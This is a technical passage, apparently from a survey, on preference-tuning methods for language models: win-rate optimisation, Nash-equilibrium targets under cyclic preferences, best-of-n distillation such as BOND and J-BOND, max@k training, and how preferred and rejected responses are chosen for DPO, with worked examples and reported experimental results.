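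Zhang and Ranganath use this result to define a family of methods they call win-rate optimisation. These methods directly maximise an average of transformed win probabilities, and they differ in the transformation, the opponent and the source of the probabilities. RLHF belongs to the family if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, because its reward margins are then the log-odds of winning. DPO and imitating the winners of paired comparisons don't belong to it. Zhang and Ranganath also object that imitation, even with perfect training, can't raise the win rate above the value given by the variance formula above. A developer who wants only a limited improvement might see that limit as an advantage.

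In their experiments, imitating the winners achieved about the win rate that theory predicts, while RLHF fell well short of its predicted win rate. They ran 72 versions of win-rate optimisation, and in 19 of them the tuned model did worse than the initial model, with a win rate below 50%.

Their case for win rate also depends on comparisons being the only evidence. Wang and colleagues consider reward models trained on labels that mark individual responses as good or bad. The reward is then the log-odds that a response is good, so its zero and scale are meaningful, and log σ(r) needs no reference response. Judgments based on these labels can differ from those based on win rate. If every response from the initial model is harmful, a model that beats it 90% of the time may still be harmful. If nearly all of the initial model's responses are fine, a win rate of 50% is no cause for concern. Developers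 who have such labels can use them to judge whether a response is good enough, which they cannot do from comparisons with the initial model alone.

### When preferences form a cycle

So far the responses have had a consistent ranking. Now consider a different prompt with three possible responses, where A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The initial model answers A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. Counting ties as half a win, the win rates over the initial model are as follows:

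- A: 0.3 + 0.5/2 = 0.55
- B: 0.2 + 0.3/2 = 0.35
- C: 0.5 + 0.2/2 = 0.60

A developer who maximised the win rate against the initial model without a KL limit would get a model that always answers C. Yet C always loses to B, the response that does worst against the initial model. C has the highest win rate only because the initial model so often answers A, which C beats.

Repeated improvement never settles on one response in this case. Once the model always answers C, the best response against it is B. The best response against B is A, and the best response against A is C again. The best response therefore depends on the opponent, which it did not with a consistent ranking.

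A group of annotators can produce a cycle even if each of them is consistent. Suppose one third of them rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. This cycle is weaker than the one in the first example, and C's win rate over the initial model falls to 53%, but no single reward for each response can reproduce these preferences.

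### A model that no opponent beats

Some researchers respond by choosing a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time. They treat preference tuning as a game between two models, in which the preferred response wins, and look for a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can win more often by changing its behaviour. For the three responses in the cycle, the equilibrium is to give each a third of the time. Any response from an opponent then wins, loses and ties equally often on average. When the ranking is consistent, the equilibrium is to always give the top response, so the Nash target differs from the others only when preferences are inconsistent.

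The duality gap measures a model's distance from equilibrium. It is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the model minus the model's lowest win rate against any opponent, and it is zero at the equilibrium. The model that always answers C has a gap of 1, the largest possible, because B beats it every time. The initial model has a gap of 0.2, because its strongest opponent wins 60% of comparisons. By this measure, the model with the highest win rate over the initial model is much worse than the initial model.

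But the equilibrium model's win rate over the initial model is exactly 50%, so by that measure it isn't an improvement, even though it can't be exploited. When preferences form a cycle, a developer may have to choose between a model that beats the initial model and one that other opponents can't exploit.

Versions used for training usually add a KL penalty for both players, which keeps the equilibrium close to π0. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that training against a single opponent represents varied preferences poorly. In their method, the model competes against several opponents at once, including earlier versions of itself. They report that it outperforms two-player methods on instruction-following benchmarks. Their convergence guarantee applies only when the opponents share one source of preferences, and not when preferences come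 from several conflicting sources, where cycles might be expected.

In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) look for the equilibrium without training the model. Their Best-of-Nash method draws a set of responses from the initial model and uses a preference model to compare every pair. It then computes the equilibrium of the resulting game and samples the final response from it. With 64 draws, this takes 2,016 comparisons, whereas ordinary best-of-n needs 64 reward scores.

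They prove that the duality gap is at most three times the preference model's error multiplied by a coverage term, if the number of draws is large enough. The coverage term is one divided by the probability of the initial model's least likely response. For the cycle above it is 5, so an error of 0.01 would keep the gap to at most 0.15. For a language model with billions of possible responses, the term is so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing, and the required number of draws is far more than 64. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case, so the argument for using this one in practice depends on the experiments.

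In those experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model generated the responses, and another language model compared the selected ones with reference answers from each dataset. The win rates below are therefore against those answers, not against the initial model. The last column shows results for a simpler rule, called Borda, which picks the response with the highest average win probability against the other 63.

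| Dataset | Initial model | Best-of-Nash | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 45.7% |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the draws, and computing an equilibrium adds one to three points. With 100 prompts per dataset, the standard error of each win rate could be as high as five points, so these differences may be due to chance. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the results are similar because the Borda choice beat every other response in 73.8% of the sets of 64 responses they examined, and the equilibrium then consists of that response alone. The leading responses can therefore have formed a cycle in at most about a quarter of the sets. Any such cycle is in the preference model's judgments, which may not match what people would choose.

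They also compared Best-of-Nash with best-of-n on HelpSteer2, using 128 draws. Best-of-Nash reached 68.0% and best-of-n 64.0%, up from 47.0% for the initial model. Both methods used the same underlying network and training data, but Best-of-Nash used a preference model that compares pairs, while best-of-n used a Bradley-Terry reward model. The four-point difference therefore reflects both the preference model and the equilibrium. The preference model probably accounts for most of the difference, since Borda used the same one and came very close to Best-of-Nash.

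## How is a model trained to match best-of-n?

Choosing the best of 64 samples takes about 64 times as much compute per answer as generating one. A developer can instead draw the extra samples during training and teach the model to produce in one sample what best-of-n produces in n, which is a form of distillation. Because the best-of-n distribution has an exact formula, the developer knows what distribution the model should match. The methods below differ in how they measure the model's distance from that distribution, and in whether they aim at a large n from the start or work up to it.

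### Training on the winners

The simplest method is supervised training. For each prompt, the developer runs best-of-n on the initial model and trains the model to make the winning response more likely, as if an expert had written it. Sessa and colleagues cite RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) and Meta's Llama 2, both from 2023, as examples.

This training minimises the forward KL divergence

KL(best-of-n‖π) = average of [log P(best-of-n returns y) − log π(y | x)]

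where the average runs over the winning responses. Training can't change the first logarithm, so the divergence falls only when the winners become more likely under π. The developer needs neither quantiles nor reinforcement learning, but has to draw n responses for each training example and discards all but one.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) found in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that supervised training on the winners gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the initial model. Zhang and Ranganath trained models to imitate the winners of pairs, and these models reached about the win rate that theory predicts. The two findings are compatible because a model can reach a given win rate and still move further from the initial model than necessary.

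### Using the quantile as a reward

The backward KL divergence swaps the two distributions, so it averages over responses from the model being trained:

KL(π‖best-of-n) = KL(π‖π0) − (n − 1) · (average log Q) − log n

This is the penalised log-quantile objective that best-of-n optimises with β = 1/(n − 1), apart from a constant and a factor of n − 1. Here it is used to train the model.

The model generates a response, and the developer estimates its quantile, Q, by comparing its reward with the rewards of responses that π0 gave to the same prompt. The response's score is log Q minus a penalty, β log(π/π0). A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Amini and colleagues call this approach variational best-of-n. They point out that n affects only β, the strength of the penalty, so training toward best-of-100 takes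 no more samples per prompt than training toward best-of-4.

The quantile Q is hardest to estimate near 0, where it matters most because its logarithm falls steeply. If the developer compares a response at the 1st percentile with 16 others, there is an 85% chance that none scores lower, which makes the estimate of log Q minus infinity. Even with 200 comparisons, the chance is 13%. The developer therefore has to set a floor for the estimate or smooth it. In one experiment, Amini and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the estimates.

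They also tested how many samples the estimate needs. On 5,000 prompts, they compared the distribution of rewards in a small sample of responses with that in a sample of 600. A statistical test found a difference on 4% of prompts when the small sample had 20 responses and on none when it had 250. But the test only checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution, and these did, so passing it is weak evidence that the quantiles are accurate. A more informative result is that models trained with only 32 samples per prompt remained competitive with those trained with more. Collecting those 32 samples per prompt took ten minutes on one graphics processor, and each training run then took as long as ordinary PPO.

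### What each divergence does to variety

Forward and backward KL are both zero when the model matches best-of-n exactly, so the choice between them matters only when training is imperfect. Forward KL is large when the model rarely gives a response that best-of-n often returns. Minimising it pushes the model to cover the whole target, which can spread the model's probability too widely. Backward KL is large when the model often gives a response that best-of-n rarely returns. It increases little when the model drops a good response, so minimising it can narrow the model to a few answers.

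The four-response example shows how much the two can differ. The table below gives the distance from best-of-4 for the initial model and for a model that answers D 97% of the time and A, B and C 1% of the time each.

| | Forward KL | Backward KL | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.59 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Model that nearly always answers D | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The initial model is closer to best-of-4 than the narrow model is when measured by forward KL, because best-of-4 returns C a quarter of the time and the narrow model almost never does. The narrow model is much closer when measured by backward KL, because the initial model returns A a quarter of the time and best-of-4 almost never does.

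BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, minimises a weighted average of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence:

(1 − w) · KL(best-of-n‖π) + w · KL(π‖best-of-n)

Each update combines a supervised step on a winning response with a reinforcement learning step on the log-quantile. Sessa and colleagues tested this method on XSum, a dataset of news articles with short summaries. The initial model was a version of T5, an older language model from Google, and the reward came from a second T5 model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They set n to 8, estimated quantiles from 16 samples per prompt, and compared w = 0, 0.5 and 1.

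The equal mix of forward and backward KL kept both divergences low, whereas training on either one alone left the other higher. The mix also raised the average log-quantile about as much as backward KL alone did, and more than forward KL alone did. The results for n = 4 and n = 16 were similar. A network that learned to predict quantiles from one reference sample per prompt worked about as well as using 16 samples. Sessa and colleagues measured variety only indirectly, through the distance from the target, and did not check how much summaries of the same article differed.

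### Does distillation beat ordinary preference tuning?

Amini and colleagues first tested their method, variational best-of-n, on a small problem: training GPT-2 to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They ran each method at several strengths and looked for the models that no other model beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Variational best-of-n produced 50% of these models, DPO 42%, PPO 4%, and BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, 4%. When they used mean reward in place of win rate, DPO's share fell to 10% and PPO's rose to 33%, while variational best-of-n stayed at 50% and BoNBoN rose to 7%.

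These shares depend partly on how many settings of each method the experimenters tried and how they spaced them. Sampling with best-of-n itself still gave the best results. Its advantage was probably slightly larger than the plots show, because Amini and colleagues used the KL formula that overstates best-of-n's divergence.

Their second experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with best-of-100 as the target. A separate, larger reward model scored the summaries. The results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words. At temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO on both win rate and mean reward, but at 0.75 and 1 the two were about equal. For one post, the larger reward model gave 3.08 to the initial model's summary, 4.59 to PPO's, 6.79 to variational best-of-n's and 9.18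 to the one selected by best-of-100 sampling. Best-of-n sampling also beat every trained model on average.

The log-quantile reward made little difference at temperature 1, which is the most relevant setting for choosing a target because the best-of-n formulas describe a model sampled at that temperature. The gains at lower temperatures are still useful, because a developer can deploy a model at whatever temperature works best.

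Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, compared BOND and BoNBoN with a method that uses Q itself as the reward, which maximises win rate. They trained a version of PaLM 2 with PPO and estimated each quantile from 100 responses by the initial model. At the same divergence, this method achieved higher win rates than BOND and BoNBoN on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched them on summarisation. In theory, rewarding Q instead of log Q raises the win rate by less than one percentage point at a given divergence, so any larger difference must come from how well each method reached its target.

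### One high target or repeated small ones

A developer who distils best-of-n in a single round has to choose n in advance. Sessa and colleagues say a large n is difficult because it can cause reward over-optimisation, increases the computation needed to collect winning samples, and magnifies errors in the estimated quantiles. For example, if a response's true quantile is 0.5 but the estimate is 0.6, its target probability is 1.2 times the correct value at n = 2 and about 15 times the correct value at n = 16.

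Training for several rounds with a small n avoids the need for a large n. Training a best-of-n model to match the best of n of its own responses gives best-of-n² relative to the initial model, and k rounds give best-of-n^k. Ten rounds at n = 2 therefore reach best-of-1,024, although no round compares more than two responses. This assumes that every round succeeds completely, since an error in one round changes the model from which the next one starts.

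The developer trains the model toward the best-of-n version of an anchor model, which starts as the initial model. After each round, the newly trained model becomes the anchor. Sessa and colleagues tried this on the summarisation task with n = 2 and n = 4, updating the anchor every 1,000 training steps, and compared the results with fixed targets of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16.

With fixed targets, the reward levelled off, and sooner for smaller n. The theory predicts this because a model that matched best-of-4 perfectly would have an average log-quantile of −0.25, and training would not raise it further. With a moving anchor, the reward kept rising, faster with n = 4 than with n = 2. But when Sessa and colleagues plotted the log-quantile against KL divergence from the initial model, the fixed-target and moving-anchor versions followed essentially the same curve.

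So repeated improvement did not give a better model for the same amount of change. It did reduce the compute needed for sampling and let the developer stop at any point on the curve. The developer still has to decide how much to change the model, by choosing the number of rounds instead of n.

### J-BOND

For larger models, Sessa and colleagues developed J-BOND, which samples only three responses per prompt, two from the anchor and one from the model in training. The supervised part of the update trains on the better of the two anchor responses. The reinforcement learning part requires the log-quantile of the model's own response, which two samples can estimate only very roughly. J-BOND replaces the log-quantile with a reward of −log 16, or about −2.77, if the model's response is worse than both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise.

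The number 16 makes the reward correct on average for a median response. A response at quantile Q is worse than both anchor samples with probability (1 − Q)², so its average reward is −log 16 · (1 − Q)². At the median this is −2.77/4 = −0.69, which equals log 0.5. The approximation is close over much of the range but fails at the bottom:

| Quantile under the anchor | log Q | Average J-BOND reward |
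|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

We calculate that a model trained perfectly on this reward alone, with the KL penalty for n = 2, would beat the anchor 67.6% of the time at a divergence of 0.21 nats. Exact best-of-2 wins 66.7% of the time at 0.19 nats. The crude reward is therefore almost as good on average, but it is noisy, because the same response can receive −2.77 or 0 depending on which anchor responses it is compared with.

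J-BOND also moves the anchor continuously. After each training step, the anchor's parameters become a weighted average of their old values and those of the current model. With a weight of 2% on the current model, the anchor moves at about the same pace as one replaced every 50 steps. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, training with the averaged anchor increased reward as fast as training with a periodically replaced one, but kept the model much closer to the initial model. In a test on the 2-billion-parameter version, an additional KL penalty toward the anchor slowed the movement further and gave more reward at the same divergence.

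Sessa and colleagues then compared J-BOND on the 7-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, which they trained to maximise the ordinary reward with four strengths of KL penalty. REINFORCE's results varied a lot with the strength of the penalty. J-BOND's reward kept increasing, its divergence grew steadily, and at each divergence it reached a higher mean reward than any REINFORCE run. Repeated best-of-2 should make the divergence grow steadily, since each doubling of n after the first few rounds adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats.

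The higher reward is more surprising, because no target can give a higher mean reward at a given KL divergence than exp(reward/β), which REINFORCE was supposed to reach. If J-BOND did better on that measure, the REINFORCE runs must have ended well short of their optimum. The experiment is good evidence that J-BOND is easier to train, but it can't show that best-of-n is the better target. It also measured only the proxy reward used in training.

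Google used J-BOND in training the open-weight models Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2, a competing model of the same size, in safety and instruction following. The two models also differ in their earlier training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much J-BOND contributed.

### Where repeated improvement ends

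If nothing limits how far the model moves from the initial model, repeated best-of-n ends with a model that always gives the top response. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes this limit as the equilibrium of a game. It is similar to the Nash equilibrium discussed above, except that each model maximises the average logarithm of its chance of at least matching the other. The paper also analyses a version that blends each round's result with the previous model and the initial model, so that repeated improvement can settle before the model always gives the top response.

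How strong does the pull toward the initial model have to be? With continuous rewards, their update settles at best-of-m, where

m = β/(β − 1)

and β is the strength of the KL penalty in their game. At β = 2 it stops at best-of-2, and at β = 1.1 at best-of-11. At β = 1 or below it never stops, and the model concentrates ever more on the top response. (This formula is our calculation from their update rule.) Against a fixed initial model, β = 1 gives best-of-2 and β = 0.1 gives best-of-11. A penalty that is strong enough for a single high target can therefore be far too weak for a target that moves with the model.

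Yang and colleagues also propose WIND, an algorithm that needs less computation and replaces the log of the win probability with the win probability itself. When the KL penalty is weak, the two games have nearly the same equilibrium. In each round, WIND draws two responses per prompt and uses a preference model to compare them. SPPO, an earlier method that also trains a model against itself, draws a larger set and compares all the pairs.

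They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with WIND, SPPO and their own variant of J-BOND for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores conversations out of ten. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the right ending for a passage.

| | MT-Bench, rounds 1 and 3 | GSM8K, rounds 1 and 3 | HellaSwag, rounds 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIND | 7.99, 8.20 | 75.8%, 77.2% | 78.7%, 79.3% |
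| J-BOND variant | 7.86, 7.78 | 76.1%, 76.1% | 77.7%, 77.4% |
| SPPO | 8.03, 7.91 | 75.4%, 74.9% | 79.8%, 80.9% |

WIND was the only method that improved on all three benchmarks between the first round and the last, and it took less time to generate data. But most of the differences are small, and the comparison leaves out the initial model's scores, so we can't tell how much any method gained overall. The J-BOND variant's conversation scores fell, which shows that more rounds don't always give a better model, even though each round should in theory improve on the last.

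### A target for each group of samples

BOND's reinforcement learning step does not explicitly compute its target probabilities. Kaddour (2026) argues in *Target Policy Optimization* that ordinary policy-gradient methods do not separate the question of which responses should become more likely from the question of how the model's parameters should change to achieve this. An update can therefore overshoot or fall short, depending on settings such as the learning rate.

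His method, TPO, addresses the questions separately. It draws a group of responses from the current model, scores them, and standardises the scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It sets each response's target share of the group's probability in proportion to the response's probability under the current model times exp(standardised score). The model then trains to match these shares. The gradient on each response's log-probability is its current share minus its target share, so it reaches zero when the two agree.

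Suppose the group contains each of our four responses once. Their standardised scores are −0.82, −0.57, −0.32 and 1.70, and the target shares are 6% for A, 8% for B, 10% for C and 76% for D. These shares match the exp(reward/β) solution with β set to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 3.96. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change the shares, but unlike in best-of-n, they still depend on the relative gaps between rewards. If D's reward were 3 instead of 10, its share would fall to 61%.

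TPO is also a form of repeated improvement, because each new group comes from the latest model. Its target does not include a fixed initial model, so the target does not limit how much the model can change in total.

Kaddour tested TPO on tasks with checkable answers, not on preferences. In an artificial task where small models had to output ten symbols and were rewarded only if all ten were right, TPO's error rate was 7.4%. Versions that left out the current model's probabilities, or used the standardised scores as ordinary policy-gradient weights, had error rates above 99%. Kaddour also trained two language models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters to compare TPO with GRPO, which standardises scores in the same way but doesn't build a target. On GSM8K, both methods reached about 85% to 87%, although TPO improved faster at first. On a graph-colouring puzzle, the larger model scored about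 0.96 with TPO and close to zero with GRPO.

Standardising can turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in the target. If one of 16 equally likely responses scores 0.001 and the others score 0, that response gets 81% of the target. Kaddour acknowledges this problem. It would matter more with a learned reward model, where such a small difference could easily be noise, than with a reward based on passing tests, where the difference may be real. Best-of-n would also select the response that scored 0.001, since it ignores the size of the gap.

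### When the deployed model is itself sampled several times

Distillation assumes that users will see the model's first response. Some developers instead deploy the tuned model with best-of-n, especially for programming, where they can run tests on each attempt. Users then see the best of several responses, so a target that suits a single response may no longer be right.

Suppose the tuned and initial models each draw four responses, and the model whose best response is better wins. A model that matches best-of-4 then wins 80% of the time, the same as with one draw each, because its four draws are equivalent to 16 from the initial model. Another model with the same KL divergence, about 0.64 nats, might give just over 55% of its responses from the top tenth of the initial model's range and spread the rest evenly over the other nine tenths. It wins only 73% of the time with one draw each, but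 86% with four. The best-of-4 model uses much of its divergence to avoid bad responses, which the selection step would have removed anyway.

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) show that ordinary training can make repeated sampling less effective. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO, using the fraction of tests passed as the reward. On problems from CodeContests, the chance that a single attempt passed every test rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance that at least one of 128 attempts passed every test fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The trained model's outputs had become less varied, and it almost never produced some correct solutions that the initial model had occasionally found.

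One proposal is to train directly on max@k, the expected highest reward among k attempts. The developer draws more than k responses and considers every group of k. Each response gets credit for the highest reward in every group it belongs to. If the developer draws each of our four responses once and k = 2, there are six pairs, and the credits are 2.17 for A, 2.17 for B, 2.33 for C and 5 for D. A gets as much credit as B despite its lower reward, because C or D has the higher reward in any pair with either of them, and the pair of A and B adds the same credit to both. The log-quantile reward instead penalises the worst response most heavily.

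To make better use of each batch, Bagirov and colleagues add an approximate correction that lets the model train on responses from a slightly older version of itself. The table below gives the average fraction of tests passed by one attempt and by the best of 128 on five sets of programming problems.

| | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | LiveBench | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model, one attempt | 0.317 | 0.266 | 0.158 | 0.061 | 0.070 |
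| After max@k training, one attempt | 0.370 | 0.338 | 0.184 | 0.080 | 0.146 |
| Initial model, best of 128 | 0.710 | 0.598 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.619 |
| After max@k training, best of 128 | 0.718 | 0.616 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.710 |

The training improved both measures on every dataset, although the best-of-128 score on CodeContests, the source of the training problems, rose by less than one percentage point. Four other methods that also train for repeated sampling all lowered the initial model's best-of-128 score on both CodeContests and LiveCodeBench. How well a method estimates the gradient therefore matters, even when the target suits how the developer will use the model.

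Balashankar and colleagues apply the same idea to preferences. They ask which model has the highest win rate when both it and the initial model go through the same selection procedure, subject to a KL penalty. They prove that the answer still solves the usual penalised objective, with a different reward. For best-of-k, the reward depends only on the quantile, and it rises at the rate

k² · F(Q)^(k−1) · Q^(k−1)

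where F(Q) is the share of the tuned model's responses at or below quantile Q of the initial model. When the tuned model is still close to the initial one, F(Q) is about Q, and with k = 4 the rate is 16Q⁶. Moving a response from the very bottom to the median then raises the reward by only 0.02, while moving it from the median to the top raises it by 2.27. Under the log-quantile reward, the second move is worth 0.69 and the first is worth infinitely more.

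The exact reward depends on F, which depends on the model that the reward produces, so Balashankar and colleagues computed the two together on a simple artificial model. They found that exp(10Q) works almost as well as the exact reward for k = 4, and used it to train PaLM 2. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the results, and its judgments matched human preferences only about 77% of the time. Across several KL levels, the win rate with four draws from each model was up to 3 percentage points higher than with the best alternative on helpfulness, and up to 8 points higher on summarisation. Training for two or four draws also helped when the developer drew 32, so the developer doesn't need to know the exact number in advance.

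The right target changes again if someone selects the worst response. An attacker can resample a model until it gives a harmful answer, so a developer who cares about harmlessness may want to raise the quality of the worst of k responses. Balashankar and colleagues use −exp(−10Q), which rises steeply at low quantiles and is almost flat at high ones. It improved the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5 points over the best alternative. In their calculations, log Q also did better than Q for worst-of-k, because it also puts most weight on avoiding bad responses.

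## Should the preferred response in a pair be the best sample?

DPO needs a rejected response as well as a preferred one, whereas training on best-of-n winners needs only the winner. A developer can take the rejected response from the samples that lost. The usual recipe scores n samples with a reward model and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls this the conventional strategy. Its usual sample size, n = 5, comes from the 2024 paper that introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. Another recipe pairs the best response with a random one of the other n − 1. With n = 2, both recipes produce an ordinary comparison between two samples.

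Some developers start from a public dataset instead of sampling from their own model. UltraFeedback, whose prompts appear in most of the experiments below, comes with four responses per prompt. The version in Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe from 2024, has two, as Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*

### The target that such pairs imply

Suppose preferred responses come from a distribution πw and rejected responses from πl, and the two draws are independent. Pan and colleagues prove that the DPO loss is then lowest at

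π(y | x) = π0(y | x) · (πw(y | x) / πl(y | x))^(1/β) / Z(x)

If the preferred response is the best of n and the rejected one is a fresh draw from the initial model, the ratio is nQ^(n−1). We calculate that the target is then best-of-m, where

m = 1 + (n − 1)/β

At β = 1, DPO's target is exactly best-of-n. With five samples, the target is best-of-41 when β = 0.1 and best-of-401 when β = 0.01, the value that Xiao and colleagues used for three of their four models. The target can therefore be better than the best sample in the data. Training usually stops well short of the optimum, so Pan and colleagues may be right in practice that it is unreasonable to expect a tuned model to give much better responses than the preferred ones it trained on. But this doesn't follow from their formula when β is small.

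The target also depends on how the rejected response is chosen. If it is the worst of a separate set of n draws, the ratio becomes (Q/(1 − Q))^(n−1). With n = 5 and β = 1, the probability of a response at the 99th percentile, relative to the median response, then rises by a factor of about 96 million. If the rejected response is a fresh draw, the factor is 15, even though the preferred responses are the same.

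In practice, best-versus-worst pairs take both responses from the same n draws, so the preferred response always has the higher reward. The loss then has no finite optimum, because the model can always lower it by making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The final model therefore depends on when training stops, and we need experiments to find out which pairs work.

### More samples can make the tuned model worse

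Xiao and colleagues tuned four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO. Two were Llama 3 and Mistral base models that they had first trained to follow instructions, and two were the developers' instruction-tuned versions. Each model generated between 5 and 200 answers per UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored them. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the tuned model's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed reference model. The figures below are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

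Best-versus-worst pairs raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rate from 23.8% to 31.9% with two samples and 45.2% with five. The win rate changed little with 20 samples, at 46.9%, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The Llama base model's win rate fluctuated without a clear trend, while the win rates of both Mistral models eventually declined.

The training loss kept falling as n increased, even as the win rate dropped. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to outliers. They argue that the reward gap between the best and worst samples grows with n until the loss is nearly flat and gives little signal. But the DPO loss never uses the reward model's scores, so a larger reward gap doesn't flatten it directly. Perhaps the worst samples have obvious defects, and the model can learn to avoid those without learning what separates a good answer from an ordinary one, though the experiments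 don't test this.

### Is the preferred or the rejected response to blame?

Raising n in a best-versus-worst pair changes both responses. To separate their effects, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of their rewards. They then picked seven responses for each prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings and trained each of the four models on every dataset.

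The pair (μ + 2σ, μ − 2σ) was the best in most cases. It took Llama 3 8B Instruct to 48.2%, about three points above best-versus-worst with five samples. They repeated 11 of the pairings with 400 samples per prompt:

| Rejected response | Preferred: highest reward | Preferred: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
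| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | |

The first two rows show that the rejected response caused the damage. Replacing the lowest-scoring response with one near μ − 2σ raised the win rate by 7 points when the preferred response was the best of 400, and by 11 points when the preferred response was near μ + 2σ. If rewards follow a normal distribution, about nine of the 400 samples score below μ − 2σ, so a fairly small change in the rejected response's rank had a large effect on the win rate.

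The preferred response didn't have to be the best sample. When the rejected response was at μ or below, a preferred response near μ + 2σ did roughly as well as the top sample, and about nine of 400 samples would score above that level. With 805 questions, sampling error alone can be nearly two points, so the table can't show which of these two choices is better. But a preferred response near the middle of the range did worse. With the rejected response at μ − 2σ, the win rate rose as the preferred response's score increased.

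The last two rows show that good preferred responses aren't enough if the rejected ones are almost as good. A model trained to prefer the best of 400 over a response at μ + 2σ reached only 28.4%, while another model with the same preferred responses reached 49.1%. Still, none of the 84 models in the main experiment did worse after tuning than before.

Xiao and colleagues also tested positions three and four standard deviations from the mean. The two positions below the mean did about as badly as the lowest-scoring response, at roughly 44%. This adds little evidence, because the lowest of 200 normally distributed rewards is on average only about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so all three rules will often pick the same response.

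They recommend using the worst of five samples as the rejected response and the best of all n as the preferred one. They describe the worst of five as a proxy for μ − 2σ, but for normally distributed rewards it is about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, closer to μ − σ. The table suggests that this difference hardly matters. With this recipe, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in Llama 3 8B Instruct after 100 samples. A second reward model gave a similar result, with gains that levelled off.

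Sampling 400 responses instead of five improved the result by about one to four points, a modest gain for 80 times as many samples. Xiao and colleagues reached 49.1% by pairing the best of 400 with a response near μ − 2σ, compared with 45.2% in their five-sample run. The SimPO paper had already reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model, using ordinary best-versus-worst pairs from five samples.

### Several rejected responses at once

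Using more of the lowest-scoring samples would add little if they share the same defects. *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of choosing several rejected responses for each preferred response. They drew 32 responses per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct and always used the one with the highest reward as the preferred response. The loss falls as the model makes that response more likely relative to the whole rejected group.

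One version rejected the lowest-scoring responses. Another grouped the responses by meaning and rejected the lowest-scoring one in each group, so its rejected responses included some mediocre ones that the first version would have missed. The grouped version scored 52.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 50.8% for the first. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, it scored 39.4%, compared with 35.3%. A third version, which chose rejected responses close to as many other poor ones as possible, scored between the two on both tests.

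All three also beat best-versus-worst pairs, which scored 47.6% and 34.6%. But Gupta and colleagues trained that baseline with SimPO, so the difference reflects both the loss and the choice of responses. The comparison between their own versions is less confounded, and it is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that the lowest-reward responses aren't the most useful rejected responses.

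### How much does the quality of the preferred response matter?

Pan and colleagues argue that the preferred response matters most. They prove that if a high-reward response never appears in the training pairs, a step of DPO training leaves its probability unchanged. For example, if an annotator compared only A, B and C, the loss would contain no information about D.

The theorem describes an idealised model that can adjust each response separately. A real language model uses the same parameters for every response, so training it to prefer C to A will also change the probability of D, which could help or hurt. But the data contains no direct signal about D, which is a reason to include responses as good as D. With five samples per prompt, the preferred response comes from the top 1% of the initial model's range on only 5% of prompts. This rises to 39% with 50 samples and 87% with 200.

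Pan and colleagues show that, in the same idealised setting, DPO raises a response's probability only if the response wins more often in the data than the current model's log-ratios predict. Once the model overestimates how often the response wins, further training makes the response less likely, even though it is in the data.

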